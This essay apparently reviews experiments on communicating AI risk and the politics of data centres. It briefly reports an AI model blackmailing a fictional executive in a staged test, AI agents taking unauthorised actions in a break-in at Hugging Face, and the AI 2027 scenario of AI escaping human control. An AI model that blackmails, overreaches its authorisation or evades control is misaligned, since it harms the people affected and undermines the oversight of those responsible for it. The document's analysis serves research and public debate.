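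Developers are now trying to win over communities. After twelve Ohio cities voted to ban the largest data centres, the group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge", in which companies promise to be open about their plans, pay for their own power and use less water (WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026)). The industry's main trade association hopes Ohio will adopt a statewide policy and that the cities can eventually be persuaded to drop their bans. Trump suggested in October that developers pay communities a "dividend", and claimed that unpopular data centres became very popular once there was a financial deal.

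Two decisions on 1 December favoured the industry. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). In Missouri, the commissioners of Callaway County unanimously approved a partial tax break for another, whose developer says it will pay almost $100 million over 25 years. The head of the local electric cooperative told them that rates would rise less with the data centre than without it (KBIA, *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*, 2026). If residents believe promises like these, they could become less afraid of higher bills. Neither decision tests this properly, because the Clarksville vote was about financing a project that had begun construction earlier in the year, and officials made the decision in Callaway County.

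Other places are still tightening their rules. Nashville's six-month moratorium is expiring, but over the summer the council adopted limits on the size and location of data centres, and it is now considering a bill on how operators must dismantle old ones (WTVF's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation*). Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, is due to vote a week later on whether to ban large data centres. After opponents collected more than 11,000 signatures, Coweta County will vote on 12 January on whether to cancel the rezoning and ban all data centres (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026)).

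The new Congress, which Democrats will control, also meets in January. The Massachusetts researchers argue in Talking Points Memo that the party has an electoral reason to regulate AI because data centres are unpopular. Any national law would still need the signature of Trump, who favours fast development, or enough votes to override his veto.

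## Which ways of communicating AI risk have been tested?

In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but it ranked far below the cost of living when they decided how to vote. Campaigners and researchers have been testing messages that might change this. Their tests so far suggest that a warning can make people rate AI as slightly more dangerous, at least for a few minutes. No test has shown that a warning about AI had a lasting effect or changed what people did.

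### Headlines, a book talk and focus groups

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics often argue. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

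The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference just missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so Weber's warning that worry about one risk can reduce worry about another did not clearly apply here. The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction takes up legislators' time or research money, a question that *Anthropomorphism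 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as open. Hoes and Gilardi also list signing a petition as an outcome but report no result for it in the article.

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

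Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answers. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which exaggerates the change because the bands are wide. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

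The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and even beforehand their median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the survey by Grace and colleagues, although that survey did not ask researchers to assume unimpeded development. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from people giving the answer the speaker seemed to want, a problem Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Nobody surveyed the audience again a week or a month later.

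Two other results suggest that arguments alone do not change people's views much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read articles about safety, and their concern rose too little to distinguish from no effect. The research group AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people, and their estimates of the risk rose by 1.3% on average. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The AI Impacts figures deserve less weight because they come from an automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*.

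Campaigners have also asked people to rank messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a list of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

A forced ranking puts one message last even if they all work. It also can't show whether the top-ranked message would get anyone to act. Focus groups gave reason to doubt that it would, because people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The researchers argue for building campaigns around everyday concerns. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

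The most suggestive test came from focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which people used a dial to record their reactions to a script as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round in late July, when the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round in August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible, whereas in July they had seemed like scaremongering.

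This fits the idea that an event persuades people who distrust predictions. But the researchers do not say how many people took part, and they did not randomly assign them to the scripts. They also changed other things between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The effect may be real, but its size is unknown.

### Feeling closer and signing a petition

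Two sets of experiments on other topics were better designed and help in judging the tests on AI risk. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent a few minutes writing a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story's premise was that cuts to training grants had led to a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. In the other, with 894 people, it was that a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. Control groups read an expert's story on the same topic or wrote with the system about something unrelated.

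| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closer, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Supported the policy more, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Supported the policy more, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

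The personal story made both dangers feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed views on policy much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellites are a less divisive issue. They also measured attitudes differently in the second experiment, which may explain part of the gap. A personal story might also draw attention away from policy, since someone who has just imagined a long wait for a doctor may think about health care instead of science grants.

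A change in attitude doesn't guarantee action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models spend about seven minutes talking to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments included 14,779 people. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

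The models' approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying information was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it produced the fewest extra signatures, 16.2 points against 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation and 0.18 across eight. With so few versions, the tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a campaign that picks its message by how much it changes opinions may pick the wrong one, and every published test of AI warnings described here relied on opinions.

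### Fear and something to do about it

Health researchers have studied fear appeals for seventy years. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to get people to follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations toward the advice. The average person who saw one was therefore closer to the advice than about 61% of those who did not.

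| Type of fear appeal | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Told people that they could act or that acting would help | 0.43 |
| Did neither | 0.21 |
| Recommended doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |

Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

The usual explanation for the first two rows is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes. A frightened person can control the danger by following the advice, or control the fear by resisting the message. If the advice seems useless or too difficult, the person can only control the fear. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953 how people do this. They stop paying attention, get angry with whoever frightened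 them, or tell themselves that the threat is minor.

The strong form of the theory predicts that a threat without a remedy will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that, on average, such messages still worked, but about half as well as messages that offered one. That difference comes mostly from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways too. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages ranked poorly because people shut out reminders of their own death, but Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory behind this idea and found support for none of them.

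Other researchers still dispute whether fear appeals work at all. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who think such appeals succeed only in very rare cases. Evidence on behaviour is often missing. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

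About four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples concerned health, where people can usually follow the advice themselves. Someone worried about radon can order a test kit, but someone who writes to a member of Congress about an AI catastrophe will probably never learn whether the letter helped. So a warning about AI needs to suggest a response that people find credible. Campaigners can't honestly promise that one letter will make anyone safer, but they can name a particular rule and explain who would have to vote for it. Engagious found that conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general.

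### Scenarios, demonstrations and analogies

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might take over AI research and then escape human control. Unlike a single probability, a scenario can show how one step leads to another, and readers can compare its early chapters with what actually happens.

The cost is that added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from those before it, then:

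Chance that all ten happen = 0.9^10 ≈ 35%

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that *AI 2027* got press attention without influencing the public because people underestimate exponential growth, which makes the scenario's later events seem unrealistic. This explanation may be right, but they did not test it. The satellite experiment gives some reason to think that scenarios would work better if they described the reader's own life.

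A demonstration counters the complaint that the danger is hypothetical. The Hugging Face break-in was an accidental demonstration, but researchers can also stage one, as in the test where Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive. The audience may later find out how contrived a staged demonstration was. If the presenter explains at the start that the researchers had closed off the model's gentler options, the demonstration will be less dramatic, but the presenter won't have to retract anything.

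Historical analogies let people reason from something they already know. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons also provides a useful precedent, since rival governments agreed to limit those weapons. A favourite example is *The Day After* (1983), a television film about a nuclear war as experienced by people in Kansas. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success, but argue that it worked because Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still in living memory. AI campaigners cannot draw on memories of a comparable disaster.

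An analogy can also mislead. *Why They Disagree* (2025) includes the argument that the nuclear comparison is invalid and implies a fatalistic view of AI. The comparison is loose, because a warhead does not copy itself or write software. People may also remember the image and forget its limits, as many did with the ozone hole.

### Victims, numbers and messengers

People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported on such suicides in late August 2025. As in Janey Ensminger's case, the families' campaigning may matter more than the names. But the cases mainly support protections for children and vulnerable users, which would do little to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company. A family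 also may not want a child's death used for another cause.

Plain numbers with stated uncertainty are the easiest to defend if something goes wrong. In the road-ice experiment, people made better decisions when they were given the probability of freezing. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to figures such as unemployment reduced trust in them only slightly. But statisticians can measure unemployment, while estimates of an AI catastrophe depend mostly on judgement. If a message gives the full range of careful people's estimates, from about 0.1% to 20%, readers can pick whichever end suits them. But that range accurately describes the disagreement, and a narrower one would need a justification.

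Heads of AI companies are expert messengers, but they have an obvious conflict of interest. A commentary in Undark asked why the people building AI were the ones warning about it, and suggested that warning about a hypothetical threat is easier for executives than dealing with present harms. This suspicion is fairer when executives merely call for attention than when they ask for binding limits on their own products. The July focus groups suggest that conservatives shared some of the distrust. An independent evaluator with access to a company's records might be a more effective messenger, judging by how many experts METR's report on Anthropic alarmed. But none of these tests changed the messenger while keeping the message the same.

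### Aiming at the wrong target

Vivid examples may lead people to act on whatever is easiest to picture. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because books are full of wonderful stories about it, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. Similarly, campaigners who talk about jobs and children in the hope of getting rules against catastrophe could end up with retraining grants and age checks instead. The data-centre votes, for instance, gave people a say over buildings but not over AI systems.

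Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by increasing hype and investment and drawing attention away from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. But it accepts that executives could distract from those harms by promoting self-regulation while resisting laws.

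Campaigners can partly answer the objection by picking examples that share a cause with the danger. The agents at Hugging Face did something nobody had authorised, which is also how a loss of control would begin. A chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager are much less relevant to that danger. Campaigners can also ask for measures that help with several harms, such as independent testing and compulsory incident reporting. Engagious tested six policies, and participants supported them whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that result holds up in a proper survey, campaigners may not need to persuade everyone that extinction is possible.

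### When a dramatic prediction fails

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, and a journalist looking back in 2028 will probably quote it, even though the stated forecast was that the events would take somewhat longer on average. If what Paul Christiano described in his six-month warning does not happen, critics will be able to call it a false alarm by the summer.

How much credibility should a failed prediction cost? Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an alarmed forecaster is right to give a disaster a 30% chance this year, or that a sceptic is right to give it 1%. If the year passes quietly, then:

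Belief in the forecaster = (0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.41

One quiet year should therefore lower the listener's belief in the forecaster only from 50% to 41%. But if the forecaster repeats the 30% forecast every year, ten quiet years should lower that belief to about 3%. If the forecaster had said the disaster was certain to happen within the year, one quiet year would refute the claim.

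Listeners do not do this calculation, and some will remember only that somebody predicted doom. Forecasters can reduce the damage by giving a probability and a date, and by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. They should also expect to lose credibility if they keep being wrong, because at some point listeners are right to stop believing them.

Staying silent until the evidence is overwhelming also has drawbacks. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar* replies with a case for speaking early, summed up in its title: the larger the possible harm, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. The size of a possible harm is a good reason to investigate it, but does not justify claiming more confidence than the evidence supports.

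### Is it manipulation if the claim is true?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. By that standard, even if AI really is dangerous, that does not excuse a campaigner who chooses a picture because it frightened people most in a test rather than because it helps them understand the danger.

The persuasion experiments show that a technique's success depends little on the merits of the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI models persuaded people to sign a wide range of petitions. An opponent of regulation could have people write stories about a cure that safety rules delayed until it was too late, and that harm would probably feel just as close to them. Pictures can also leave people with false beliefs. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which photographs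 of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

The main reply is that emotion is often part of understanding. Someone who reads that a disease kills one patient in ten and feels nothing has arguably not grasped what the number means, and a photograph may help. Fear is also a reasonable reaction to a real danger. A dry presentation isn't neutral either, since a company can deliberately choose a dull table to keep the public calm, just as a campaigner chooses a picture.

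This reply is convincing for images that are typical of the danger, but not for those that are merely powerful. A useful test is whether the message would still persuade people who knew why somebody chose the example and how unusual it was. An account of the Hugging Face break-in would probably pass if it mentioned that people had told the agents to practise hacking. A claim that an AI model blackmails people 96% of the time would fail if it left out the fact that the company involved was invented. Campaigners who use the test will be somewhat less persuasive, and they may lose to opponents who don't use it.

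### Waiting for a warning shot

A common view is that how AI risk is communicated matters little, because governments will regulate AI only after a disaster. A more hopeful version is that a warning shot could be enough, meaning an incident that shows the danger but falls short of a catastrophe. Love Canal supports this view, and so do the focus groups in which Hugging Face persuaded people whom three famous executives had failed to persuade.

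But the aerosol ban of 1978 showed that disasters are not always necessary, and the study of 85 countries suggests that they are often not enough. The AI break-ins of 2026 were arguably already a warning shot, yet public opinion hardly changed in polls, and the main federal response was a voluntary accord. Most people in the August focus groups first heard about the attack on Hugging Face from the researchers, a month after the company disclosed it.

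Waiting for a disaster is also risky because nobody knows how large the first one will be. Several speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that losing control of a superintelligent system would be irreversible, in which case nobody would be left to learn from it. A smaller disaster could still lead to a bad law, because frightened legislators tend to adopt whatever proposal is already available.

That last problem is the easiest to prepare for. If Kingdon was right about policy windows, a bill on testing or incident reporting has to be written before an incident happens. Legislators could also pass conditional rules now, such as requiring a developer whose agents break into an outside system to admit independent investigators within days. Companies may find it harder to object to a rule that applies only after an event they call very unlikely. They would also need to keep complete records of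 what their agents do, since investigators could not recreate them afterwards.

Campaigners can use the time to run the missing experiment. They could randomly assign people to different warnings, offer them a real petition to sign, and ask them again a month later what they think. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in the share of people who sign would take nearly 1,800 people in each group. Researchers have already recruited 10,800 people to read headlines, so groups of this size are feasible.
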